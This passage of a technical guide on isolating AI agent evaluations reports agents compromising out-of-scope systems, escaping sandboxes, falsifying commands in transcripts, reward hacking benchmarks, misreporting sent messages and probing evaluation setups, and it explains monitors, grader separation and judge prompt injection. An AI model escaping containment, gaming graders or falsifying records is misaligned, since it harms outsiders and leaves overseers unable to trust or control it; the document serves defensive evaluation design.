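Accurate instructions help more, but they do not block access to out-of-scope systems. The ExploitGym prompt included a rule that agents must use only one specified vulnerability and would fail if they used another approach. METR found that the agents discussed this rule extensively and tried hard to get around it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its production coding software and system prompt reduced the tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the baseline. However, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and at that scale even a small remaining rate can produce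 an incident.

An operator can find out directly what the sandbox can reach. The test has to run inside the finished sandbox, under the agent's user account and with the settings of the real run. If the task uses several containers, it has to run in each one. It should try to:

- look up an outside name
- connect to a server that the operator owns, by name and by numeric address, over both IPv4 and IPv6
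- send data to that server as well as request it
- get each permitted service to contact that server
- reach the host, other sandboxes and the address that supplies cloud credentials

The operator then checks the server's log, because a request can get out even if no reply comes back. The connections to the operator's server should succeed from an unrestricted computer, because otherwise a broken test could make an open network look closed. A harness can repeat a short version of the test at the start of every run and abort if a forbidden connection succeeds.

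Such a test finds open routes, but it would probably have missed the flaw at OpenAI. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed, but agents got through about 35 hours later.

Anthropic asks its partners to look for unknown flaws by having the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The attempt runs under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants partners to do this at length, since the evaluation itself may involve thousands of runs. A failed attempt is evidence only about that model and that amount of effort.

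A commentary in SC Media recommends keeping a dated record of each run's harness version, target list and the network policy actually in force. If someone finds a fault months later, the operator can identify the affected runs without reconstructing them from old logs. The commentary also suggests that customers require evaluators to report any fault in shared infrastructure used for the customers' runs, even if it was found during another customer's test.

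### Invented names that nobody else can claim

Irregular recommends checking a fictional company's name again before each run. This would catch some collisions with real companies, but a reviewer can still overlook an obscure site, and someone could register the name during the run.

The check also gives the wrong answer for software packages. In Mythos 5's scenario, a search for the package name would have found no problem, yet the agent could publish malware under that name because it was unclaimed. The risk depends on whether anyone, including the agent, can claim the name.

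Reserved domain names, such as `example.com` and those ending in `.test`, solve this problem because nobody can register them, so they don't need rechecking. An operator who needs a more realistic name can buy an ordinary domain and keep renewing it. If the sandbox leaks, requests to that domain go to the operator's own server, which can raise an alarm.

Public package registries have no equivalent set of reserved names. The operator could publish a harmless placeholder, but PyPI's policy allows the removal of packages that only hold a name, and owning the name would not make an open network safe. A better option is a private registry inside the sandbox that contains the fictional package, with no route to the public registry.

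### The rules that evaluators adopted

Anthropic published its rules on 31 August 2026. It asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them, and it says it follows them internally. The rules don't apply to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards. UK AISI announced changes to its tests, and OpenAI announced changes to its research systems.

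| | Anthropic | UK AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None by default, with only the model's API reachable | Staff must justify it | High-risk jobs get no direct or indirect access, apart from a cached service for specific needs |
| Protection around the sandbox | Hardened sandbox, with API keys outside it | Fine-grained network controls for cyber ranges | VM-based sandboxes, with separate network controls for the sandbox and the wider cluster |
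| Checks | Verify the configuration before every evaluation and let the model probe the sandbox | Check that tasks are correct and solvable | Attack its own systems regularly with its own models |
| Monitoring and stopping | A live monitor alerts a person and ends any run that goes out of scope | Live monitoring can flag or block actions | A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and staff pause activity they can't quickly clear |

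Anthropic admits that its cyber evaluations relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When it searched recent internal evaluations, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It has since added a classifier to its own evaluations that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

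OpenAI's process is slower. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. An agent can do a lot in an hour, as the rapid spread of the Hugging Face credentials shows. OpenAI is also working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made this judgement in hindsight, already knowing the details of the incident. An alert also does not help if staff let the run continue, as happened in June. The new expectation that staff pause a run when in doubt addresses that failure more directly than a better detector would.

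A monitor also needs reliable records. METR found that agents had falsified some of the commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The cases it found were small and obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. The operator should therefore keep a log of network traffic outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit it, and compare the log with the transcript.

### Whether a realistic test needs the internet

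Irregular argues for controlled internet access because a closed test could underestimate what a model could do in an attacker's hands. A developer could then release the model with safeguards that are too weak, and the mistake would harm the public. This is a serious objection to closing every test, particularly for tasks that measure how a model gathers information about a target.

Most tasks don't need live access to outside systems, however. An operator can copy packages, documentation and websites in advance, then run a closed version first to see which tasks fail without internet access. Only those tasks need a decision about access. If the closed version leads to an underestimate, a later test can correct it, whereas an attack on an outsider harms someone who never agreed to take part. Irregular expects that better use of existing safeguards would prevent most such incidents today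 but may not be enough for stronger models. That is a reason to grant access more sparingly as models improve.

Anthropic's rules allow for Irregular's argument. When a test of a pre-release model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to open the network, which seems right given how long several of the 2026 incidents went unnoticed.

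Blocking internet access can create new problems if nobody adapts the tasks that need it. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, in an environment that blocked the internet. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible, but the agent couldn't get the files and tried to compromise Artifactory to reach them. Operators who block internet access therefore need to check every task for links and downloads, and supply the missing files or drop the task.

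## Results that come back from the sandbox

A sandbox with no network and no keys still has one way out, because the harness has to collect the results. Untrusted code or an untrusted agent produced everything that comes back. This output can contain a false score, attack the programs that read it, or mislead the people and models that review it.

### From the sandbox to the grader

| What comes back | What reads it | What can go wrong |
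|---|---|---|
| Score file or test report | Harness | The agent writes the score itself or changes the program that writes it |
| Answer or data file | Parser or grader | The file runs as code, crashes the grader or exhausts its memory |
| Source code | Test program | The submitted code changes the tests while they run |
| Free-text answer | Model that acts as judge | The text persuades the judge to award a pass |
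| Logs and transcripts | Log viewer, reviewer or monitoring model | The text runs as a script or hides what happened |

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* points out that in FrontierSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the agent can write a winning score to the result file before grading starts. If the grading script then stops early, the harness reads the score the agent wrote.

Parsing an agent's answer can run code contained in it. Zheng and colleagues found graders that load the agent's files in formats such as Python's pickle, which can contain code as well as data. That code can falsify the score if the grader runs in the agent's container, and it gets the operator's permissions if the grader runs on the host, as Inspect's scorers do.

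A crash during grading can also help the agent. MLE-bench, which uses machine learning competitions as tasks, catches any error in its graders and returns no score, and later steps don't treat the missing score as a failure. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader in a converted benchmark task that reserved as much memory as the submission specified. A submission that specified a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory.

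Model judges are vulnerable to prompt injection. WebArena, a web navigation benchmark, inserts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where the answer begins and ends, so the judge may read part of it as instructions. Clear markers help, as does having the judge assess specific claims instead of the whole transcript. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide by a Terminal-Bench reviewer, reports that the benchmark's third version allows model judges only in rare cases, when the task's author can show that the judge almost never makes a mistake, for example because several different models always agree. But models that agree about ordinary answers could still all misjudge one written to deceive them.

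Logs are risky even after grading. A log viewer in a browser may run a script that the agent printed, unless the viewer treats the log as plain text. Terminals interpret control characters, so a log can overwrite its own lines when displayed in one. And if the operator asks a coding agent to summarise the failed runs, any instructions in the logs reach an agent that may have the operator's permissions.

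A transcript is also weak evidence of whether an agent cheated. Zheng and colleagues' system, BenchShield, used records from the evaluation infrastructure to classify runs with 96% accuracy. A model given only the task, transcript and outcome reached 36%. The 96% excludes 18 of the 144 runs, on which BenchShield reached no verdict. Counting those as errors would lower its accuracy to 84%.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

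*Reward hacking* is when an agent earns a score without doing the intended task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* reports how BenchJack, which is built on a coding agent, audited ten popular benchmarks for opportunities to do this. BenchJack first works out how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then searches for eight classes of flaw. Finally, it builds an attack and runs it through the benchmark's normal entry point. The attack can use only information and actions available to a model under test.

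| Class of flaw | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests alongside files that the agent added |
| Answers come with the test | NetArena publishes its questions and answers in its code repository |
| Grader executes the agent's output | AgentBench evaluates some answers as Python code |
| Answer can instruct a model judge | WebArena doesn't separate the answer from the judge's instructions |
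| Text matching is too loose | Some WebArena tasks accept any answer that contains the right word |
| Scoring logic has gaps | MLE-bench doesn't count a grader's crash as a failure |
| Harness trusts output it can't verify | FrontierSWE reads a score file that the agent can write |
| Agent has unnecessary permissions | AgentBench gives its database container control of the host's Docker |

BenchJack found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, where the attack worked on all the database tasks but not on the rest. The number of flaws is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is, because most flaws affected either one task or every task. Relatively few flaws came from shared environments, but these tended to expose the whole benchmark.

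The scores show what an attacker who has studied a benchmark's code can achieve, and attackers without that knowledge do worse. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three frontier models to cheat but didn't show them the grading code. The models found a way to cheat in 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) from five terminal benchmarks, including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* reports a figure of over 15% for five such benchmarks. The two figures are probably not independent, because the dataset cited in the second paper contains 3,632 successful attacks, the same number that Zeng and colleagues report.

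BenchJack's developers also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round, the original attacks almost never worked. But BenchJack then found new ones, and only four of the repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified were still highly vulnerable. The researchers blame the design of these benchmarks, since patching the code doesn't help much when the agent and grader share an environment.

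They repeated the process for up to three rounds on the four benchmarks that had responded best. The share of hackable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, a desktop computing benchmark. BenchJack was used both to attack the benchmarks and to measure success, so zero means only that BenchJack found no remaining hackable tasks.

### Moving the grader elsewhere

Zheng and colleagues examined 419 instances of reward hacking in 178 task packages and estimated which ones each protection would have prevented by itself. Four types of weakness concern what the agent can reach or influence: it sees hidden material, controls the grader's files, passes in files it shouldn't, or supplies the score. For each of these types, grading in a separate environment would have removed the problem in 82–95% of the affected packages. Blocking the network would have removed only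 about 2%, because most of the attacks were local. None of the protections would have fixed graders that treat errors as passes or tests that accept bad work.

But attackers can adapt to a separate grader. Zeng and colleagues moved the grading of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into a new sandbox, then had one copy of a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, attack each grader while another copy repaired it. Each repaired grader had to pass a review and accept known good solutions, and the task had to remain solvable by an agent starting afresh. The table shows the results for the stronger Claude Opus 5 as percentages of attempts.

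| Grading | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published hints | Attacks with the grader's source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separate sandbox | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Separate sandbox and repairs | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Separation alone barely slowed an attacker who could read the grader, partly because the harness copied too many files into the new sandbox. The harness had run each reference solution, noted which files changed, and used them to make a deliberately broad list of files to copy, which typically included the whole working directory. In a task to repair Astropy, an astronomy library, that directory included test files, so the agent's tests could replace the real ones. The first change to the harness was to copy only the file the agent had to fix.

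### Running the tests without trusting their verdict

Even with a short file list, the grader must run the agent's code for most coding tasks, and a fresh environment is no longer trustworthy once that code starts. Houlamy and colleagues therefore designed SplitBench, which runs the tests in one place and judges the results in another.

SplitBench's threat model assumes that the agent knows everything about the grading except the hidden test data and a random seed chosen by the operator. It also assumes that the agent's code will take over the environment where the tests run. It treats the containers or VMs, SplitBench's own components and the benchmark's authors as trusted.

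One of their examples is a task to add a feature to a small scripting language, so that asking for every second letter of "abcdef" returns "ace". Grading proceeds as follows:

1. SplitBench stops the agent's environment, along with anything still running there.
2. It copies out the files that the agent changed in the folders meant for its work. The copying takes place without network access, runs none of the agent's code and leaves behind test files and build caches. The task limits the number and total size of the files.
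3. It adds those files to a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the language's interpreter.
4. A small program called an adapter receives the test expression without the answer, runs it through the interpreter and reports the result.
5. SplitBench accepts the report only if it is a single piece of structured data with the expected fields and within a size limit.
6. A trusted program called the Oracle, which holds the answers outside the test environment, compares the reported value with "ace".
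7. SplitBench destroys the test environment.

A forged message that all the tests passed has no effect here, because the Oracle requires the value itself. Crashes, timeouts and malformed reports count as failures. If the container software itself fails, the attempt gets no verdict. Some simpler tasks don't require running any of the agent's code. If the answer is a list of chess moves in a file, for example, the Oracle can just read the file.

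AI agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. The median conversion cost about $10 and took just under two hours. The total cost was about $3,000, not counting coordination and later rework. Most of the other 22 tasks needed something SplitBench can't grade, such as a running service, special privileges or a speed target. Agents took about as long to attempt the converted tasks as the originals.

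The old and new graders agreed on 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. Of the 18 disagreements, five arose because the old grader passed work whose tests had crashed, and 12 because the agent had changed or added test files. The last involved a program that behaved differently from run to run.

Houlamy and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 attack every converted task with access to the grading code but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 126 (75%) of the 168 attempts that the model's own safeguards didn't stop. None of the 42 successful attacks exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. In 33 of them, the original tests were too weak. For instance, one attempt at a token-counting task passed by submitting a file containing every number below ten million.

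This is good evidence that the separation protects scores, but it is little evidence about the host's safety, because the attacker had instructions not to escape the container or attack the network controls. Of 429 attacks written during the conversions, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers kept a conversion only if it rejected every attack written for it.

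Comparing SplitBench's 25% with the 63% in Zeng and colleagues' study would also be wrong. The attackers used different models, and Zeng and colleagues let theirs read the test scripts, which often contain the answers.

An operator who can't convert a benchmark still has easier options, such as Harbor's separate grading sandbox with a short list of files. Harbor has also added a tool that runs submitted code as an ordinary user inside the grading container. The answers remain in that container, protected only by file permissions and the kernel, but this is better than grading where the agent worked.

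### When the benchmark's author is also untrusted

SplitBench runs the Oracle on the operator's machine, with limits on time and memory. It checks the code for forbidden imports, but Houlamy and colleagues say this check "does not confine a hostile Oracle". In a third-party pack, the Oracle and any other grading scripts are programs written by a stranger.

The operator would therefore have to run the Oracle in its own sandbox, preferably a VM with no network, keys or shared folders. The sandbox would receive the answers and the agent's output and return only a pass or fail. If the Oracle also attaches a written reason to a failure, the operator should discard the reason or treat it like any other untrusted log. The adapter and build scripts need less attention because SplitBench already assumes that an attacker controls the environment where they run.

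Each SplitBench task sets its own limits on files and output and its own list of permitted websites, so a hostile author could make them useless. The operator also needs to set maximums that a task can lower but not raise.

None of this prevents an author from writing an Oracle that passes wrong answers written in a style typical of one company's model. The operator can test the Oracle on work whose correct verdict is known, such as the reference solution, an empty answer and a plausible wrong one. These checks are good at catching careless mistakes, but a deliberately biased Oracle could pass them all. For an important comparison, a second person can write another Oracle. SplitBench stores the evidence behind each verdict, so the new Oracle can judge the same work without another agent run.

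### State left behind by earlier runs

Separate grading can still give the wrong score if something from an earlier test remains. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to write one program that works in both Python and C. The original grader runs the Python version and then the compiled C version in the same environment, so the Python version can replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer. SplitBench prevents this by running each test, or group of tests that belong together, in its own copy of the environment.

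Contamination can also pass between runs. Files, background processes, databases and package caches can survive a run, as can files that an agent stores in a shared account with the model provider. The notes that OpenAI's agents left in the company's package service persisted this way, outside any one container. The grader can carry contamination too. In AgentBench, an answer that runs as code can make the grading process pass every later task, even if the harness gives each agent a new container.

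An agent's long-term memory needs the same treatment. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark for agents, classifies contaminated memory both as a harm an attack can cause and as a starting point for later attacks. The run in which an agent saves a malicious instruction may therefore look harmless, and the damage may appear in another task.

Contamination between runs can look like a difference between models. Suppose 1% of runs leave something behind that affects every later run, and an operator tests five models in turn with 20 runs each. If the sandbox is never reset, contamination would affect, on average, about 9% of the first model's runs and 59% of the last model's. The last model's score could be much too high or too low, depending on what the earlier runs left behind.

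Zheng and colleagues found that resetting the environment between runs would not, by itself, have prevented any of the reward hacking they studied. This is probably because the agents carried out each attack within a single run, so the finding isn't a reason to skip resets.

A reset has to cover everything a run can write to, including attached storage, test accounts, local services and the grading process. Deleting the container may leave most of these untouched. The operator can reset without rebuilding everything each time. SplitBench builds the agent's program once, before exposing it to any test, and gives each test a new copy.

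The operator can test the reset by leaving a random marker in every writable place during one run and searching for the markers in the next. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend a related precaution, which is to hide a random value, called a *canary*, where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a canary turns up in an agent's answer, the agent has reached something it shouldn't have, and the operator should not trust the score. This check would miss an agent that reads a hidden answer and submits it without the canary. If the answers, the grader's files and each earlier run have different canaries, the operator can tell which boundary failed when one turns up.

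## Matching isolation to the kind of task

Few evaluations need all of these protections. A new VM for every attempt adds little protection when an operator tests an agent on their own bug-fixing exercises, but an ordinary container is too weak when the task is to break into a network. Operators can sort tasks into *evaluation tiers*, which are groups of tasks that share rules for isolation, network access, credentials and monitoring.

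UK AISI describes its aim as "matching containment to the risk of the work". In its description of its toolkit, the institute divides its sandboxing protocol into three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model gets and whether it can run code, host isolation protects the machine, and network isolation controls contact with outside systems. An operator can be strict on one axis and relaxed on another. For example, an agent that can only call a fake calendar needs little host isolation because it can't run code. The institute expects senior staff and technical leads to choose the level case by case. A small team may not have both, so it needs a more fixed procedure.

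### Six questions before a run

1. Who wrote the pack? This includes everyone whose code the pack runs. An operator's own task is partly third-party if its test script installs the latest version of a stranger's package.
2. Has anyone reviewed this exact version? A review of last month's version doesn't count, and neither does a listing in a public registry. The reviewer must have looked for hostile code as well as broken graders.
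3. Does the pack contain harmful content by design? Harmful requests and planted instructions make it adversarial. If the agent has to attack software or networks, it belongs in the offensive-security tier.
4. What can the tools change? The operator should list everything outside the sandbox that a tool can alter, such as a mailbox, a cloud account or a shared folder, and replace each item with a copy where possible.
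5. Does any task need the network? Running the reference solutions offline is a better way to find out than reading the pack's description.
6. How good is the agent at security work? A strong model needs a stronger boundary, even for the same tasks.

The first three answers determine the tier, and the other three can tighten its rules. If a pack fits two tiers, the operator should use the stricter rule in each column of the table below. For instance, an unreviewed pack of planted instructions needs both a disposable VM and simulated services.

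UK AISI found that advanced models, when prompted to escape, could frequently do so through exposed Docker sockets and privileged containers. This doesn't show how often they would try unprompted, but an operator can't assume that such a mistake is too obscure for the agent to exploit. The answer to the last question also changes with each new model, which is how UK AISI's rules on internet access became outdated before its July incident.

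### Five evaluation tiers

The entries are minimums. A dagger marks those based on published guidance or practice, and the others are inferences from the incidents and experiments.

| Tier | Host isolation | Network | Credentials | Monitoring | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own harmless tasks | Container with no writable host folders † | None unless a task needs it † | None in the container | Saved logs, and limits on time and spending | New container for each attempt † |
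| Reviewed third-party tasks | The same, with images fixed by digest † | None by default †, or an allowlist that the operator wrote | None in the container | The same, plus a network log outside the sandbox | The same, plus any shared services |
| Unreviewed third-party tasks | Disposable VM around the containers, harness and grader | Only the broker for model calls, with downloads in a separate build step | Temporary token for the broker | Alert on any other outside connection | Delete the VM after the evaluation |
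| Adversarial tasks | gVisor or a VM † | Simulated services only † | Fictional ones † | Record of commands, file changes and requests | New sandbox † and restored services † for each attempt |
| Offensive-security tasks | VM †, with a new one for each attempt | No internet unless someone justifies it † | Nothing real, and API keys outside the sandbox † | Live monitor that can end the run †, and a person on call | Delete the VM, its targets and any accounts |

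The daggers in the first two rows refer mainly to Inspect's defaults, which include a separate sandbox for every sample. UK AISI also recommends that operators who want to control updates pin images by digest.

For adversarial tasks, some of the support comes from what researchers did, which is weaker evidence than a recommendation. *HarnessRisk* has 128 cases, each with its own workspace files, mock-service records, synthetic credentials and network policy. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* used fresh Docker containers, which provide less host isolation than the table specifies. The table's stronger boundary comes from *Isolation Levels*, METR's documentation for its evaluation platform, Hawk.

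The offensive-security row combines UK AISI's recommendation of VMs for high-risk evaluations with the rules that Anthropic and UK AISI adopted after their incidents.

Everything in the row for unreviewed packs is inferred. The VM surrounds the harness and grader because a container around the agent doesn't protect the operator from a hostile dataset loader. METR similarly warns that in Hawk, a task's Python code runs in the same process as the evaluation, outside the sandboxes.

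METR would set a higher minimum for the first two tiers. At Hawk's `standard` level, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container and the task defines its own network settings. At the `strict` level, containers run without special privileges on gVisor or a microVM, and only the operator can grant internet access. METR tells users to choose `strict` for every evaluation that can run that way and says most tasks need no changes. This is good advice for anyone who already has such a platform. The table is more lenient because an operator with one computer would have to build each layer themselves.

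Two features of Hawk are worth copying in any tier. Hawk won't start an evaluation if it can't apply all of the `strict` controls, so a missing component can't leave an agent in an ordinary container without the operator noticing. It also lets the operator raise the isolation level for a single task but not lower it below the level of the whole set.

Two sandboxes can meet the same entry in the table and still differ in strength. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which rates the strength of each of seven layers from 0 to 4. A rule that the agent can ignore scores 1, software that the agent can't bypass but an operator could reconfigure scores 2, and a kernel restriction that nobody can undo scores 3. A layer scores 4 if the thing it protects doesn't exist inside the sandbox,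 as when a VM has no network card.

The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. That threshold seems too low for offensive-security tasks. The article estimates that OpenAI's network boundary scored 2 before the Hugging Face breach, yet agents got through it. The taxonomy also has no layer for what happens after containment fails, so a high score doesn't show that the operator can stop a run or revoke its keys.

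### Simulated tools

An operator testing how an agent handles email can give it a real mailbox with restricted permissions or a simulated one. A real mailbox behaves as users' mailboxes do, but the operator cannot take back a message once a stranger has read it.

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack for *CLAWSBENCH*. Each is a separate program that accepts the same kinds of request as the real service and stores its data in a small database. To make the copies accurate, they recorded requests and responses from real accounts and compared the copies' responses with them. The comparison revealed 11 recurring kinds of bug in the copies and 65 quirks of the real services.

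The harness saves a snapshot of the database before each task. The agent then reads, sends and deletes as it would on the real service. Afterwards, the grader compares the database with its earlier state, and the harness can restore the snapshot so that the next attempt starts from identical data. The grader therefore doesn't depend on the agent's own account, which can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 sometimes sent a message to Slack's built-in bot by mistake and reported that the message had reached the right person.

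The benchmark has 44 tasks. Twenty test ordinary work and are scored from 0 to 1. The other 24 tempt the agent to do something harmful, such as forwarding confidential figures, and are scored from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing gets 0, and an irreversible harmful action makes the score negative. Li and colleagues ran each task five times in 33 combinations of model, agent software and instructions, which produced 7,224 usable runs.

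The table shows the results for OpenClaw, an agent framework, when agents had instructions for each service and a list of safety and working rules. A task counts as completed if it scores 0.8 or more.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Safety tasks completed safely | Safety tasks with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 50% | 23% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 48% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 48% | 10% |
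| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 41% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 26% | 23% |

The differences in harmful actions are uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 (8–40%) and GPT-5.4 (0–15%) overlap. The comparison without any added instructions is clearer. The harmful rate was 0–4%, but agents also completed only 0–8% of ordinary tasks. A low harmful rate can therefore mean that the agent couldn't use the tools, so operators should always report it with the completion rate.

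Simulation lets researchers observe harm they could never allow on a real account. In one task, a document said not to change any contracts until the client had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, noticed the instruction but dismissed it as planted, because one of its safety rules told it to reject planted instructions. It then changed all five contracts. An operator who tested the safety rule only on planted instructions would have missed this side effect.

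The simulated services have no rate limits, network delays or other users making changes at the same time, so they can't test how an agent handles a slow service or a colleague's conflicting edit. The scores also depend on details that a real service wouldn't have. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 OpenClaw runs after it saw a warning that authentication was disabled, but it carried on after seeing the same warning in Codex. These refusals partly explain its low harmful rate in OpenClaw in the table.

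Comparing two database snapshots can also miss an agent that only reads a confidential file, because reading may leave the data unchanged. Detecting the read requires a log of requests as well.

A fake mailbox also doesn't protect the machine the agent runs on. The agents in *CLAWSBENCH* worked through a terminal, and all six models probed the evaluation's set-up, for example by listing environment variables or trying to open the databases directly. GPT-5.4 made 1,471 direct requests to local services in Codex, compared with 25 in OpenClaw, which permits only six shell commands by default. Some of those requests may have been ordinary attempts to use the simulated services. Li and colleagues made the task files readable only by root and ran every trial in a cloud sandbox. Simulated tools can replace most of the host isolation only if the agent has no shell or other way to run code.

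### Running a public pack of 200 tasks

Suppose an operator downloads a pack of 200 coding tasks that nobody they trust has reviewed, and wants five attempts at each. The table requires only one disposable VM around the whole evaluation, but this operator uses a new VM for each of the 1,000 attempts, which also keeps the attempts from affecting one another, and runs the harness in a separate disposable VM.

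1. Pin the version. The operator records the pack's digest or full commit hash and replaces every image tag with a digest. Everything from here on uses that copy.
2. Read the files. Code that runs outside the containers comes first, followed by compose files, set-up and test scripts, prompts and hidden files. The checklist in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* includes internet access for tasks that involve no web browsing, and graders that trust test reports, logs or screenshots the agent could have altered. The operator also looks for real company names, unregistered package names and tasks that ask for something that isn't there.
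3. Build offline. A throwaway VM downloads the packages and base images, with access only to the registries it needs. The operator then disconnects it and builds the images from those local copies.
4. Run the reference solutions without an agent. All 200 should pass, and an empty answer should fail. The solutions are also a stranger's code, so they run in the same kind of VM. The operator repairs or drops any task that fails.
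5. Test what the finished sandbox can reach. Permitted services need testing too, because METR notes that a host missing from Hawk's `strict` allowlist shows up as failed connections inside the attempts and not as an error from the platform. The harness could count those as the model's mistakes.
6. Pilot ten tasks with the agent. The operator picks unusual ones, such as those with several containers or the longest time limits, and reads the transcripts and network logs in full.
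7. Run all 1,000 attempts. The harness starts each VM from the same saved image and deletes it afterwards. An unexpected outside connection stops the whole evaluation until someone has explained it.

A plain text viewer inside a VM is the safest tool for reading a downloaded project. Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. The company fixed them by loading project settings later, but a text viewer never loads those settings.

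Someone working on a laptop could run the build in Docker Sandboxes. According to the University of Cambridge, the host's environment variables and secrets stay outside the sandbox unless the user passes them in. During the evaluation, Inspect's option for prebuilt images skips building. If an image is missing, Inspect stops with an error before the first attempt.

Ten pilot tasks are too few to show that the pack is sound. If ten of the 200 tasks had a dangerous fault, a random pilot of ten would miss all of them about 59% of the time. The operator therefore reads every task and runs every reference solution first, and the pilot consists mostly of unusual tasks.

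### The added time and cost

Starting the VMs takes little time. *Agent Sandboxing*, an online guide, puts a microVM's start-up at 100–500 milliseconds, in line with the figures for Firecracker and Kata. *Orchard* (2026), which describes an open-source system for training agents, reports that creating a sandbox took 11.75 seconds when 1,000 were running in parallel. Creating all 1,000, running four commands in each and deleting them took 26 seconds.

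| Start-up figure | Per attempt | 1,000 attempts, one at a time | 1,000 attempts, 16 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast microVM (*Agent Sandboxing*) | 0.1 s | 1.7 min | 6 s |
| Slow microVM (*Agent Sandboxing*) | 0.5 s | 8.3 min | 31 s |
| Edera's VM, extra time over Docker | 0.74 s | 12.3 min | 46 s |
| Sandbox under heavy load (*Orchard*) | 11.75 s | 3 h 16 min | 12 min |

If each attempt takes ten minutes and 16 run at a time, the whole evaluation takes about ten and a half hours. The slowest figure in the table adds only 2% to that. It would add about 14% if attempts took 86 seconds, the average in Airlock's tests.

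Preparing the environment can take longer than starting the VM. *Readie* (2026), which presents a fast sandbox for agents' code, attributes long start-up times to loading packages and datasets, and starts from a memory snapshot that already contains them. It aims only for container-level isolation, so it wouldn't meet the minimum for this pack. However, the operator gets some of the same benefit by installing everything during the offline build.

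Monitoring can also add more time than the VM. In Hawk's most locked-down Kata sandbox, a new program can't start until the system has recorded it. On half a processor, METR measured about 35 program starts a second in a loop, compared with about 410 in a Kata sandbox without the wait. At those rates, a build that starts 10,000 programs one after another would take about four and a half minutes longer. Running 1,000 attempts, 16 at a time, would then take about four and a half hours longer, far more than any start-up time in the table. The slowdown largely disappears when many programs start in parallel, so the pilot should include the pack's slowest build.

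Someone without suitable hardware can rent it. *Tide* (2026), a paper on memory use in microVMs, reports that hosted agent platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and E2B already run each agent in its own microVM, because a shared kernel is too weak a boundary between customers. Those customers don't know one another, much as an operator doesn't know the person who wrote an unreviewed pack.

gVisor is another inexpensive option. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, estimates that gVisor adds 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection and makes sequential file reads 20–40% slower. The paper considers this acceptable because each model response takes 500–3,000 milliseconds and doesn't depend on reading files. That argument is weaker for coding tasks, where building software and running tests can account for much of the time.

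The drawbacks of stronger isolation are greatest for tasks that need a graphics processor. None of Hawk's hardened runtimes can give a sandbox access to one, so METR runs these tasks in ordinary containers. When the tasks involve untrusted code, METR recommends cutting off the internet, monitoring more closely, having people approve actions or using dedicated machines. VMs can also hide activity from a company's security software. Anthropic's business customers found that their tools couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's VM, and Anthropic could offer only logs to read afterwards.

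In this example, though, people's time is likely to be the main expense. Reading 200 tasks at five minutes each takes nearly 17 hours. Some of that reading is needed anyway, since a broken grader or an impossible task would spoil the results on any machine.

### Isolation and realism

Isolating the host from the agent has little effect on how realistic a test is, because an agent in a VM still sees an ordinary computer. In the first version of Claude Cowork, the whole agent ran in a full VM as an ordinary Linux user, and Anthropic says Claude had no awareness of the sandbox. A container with missing commands and odd permissions might be easier to recognise.

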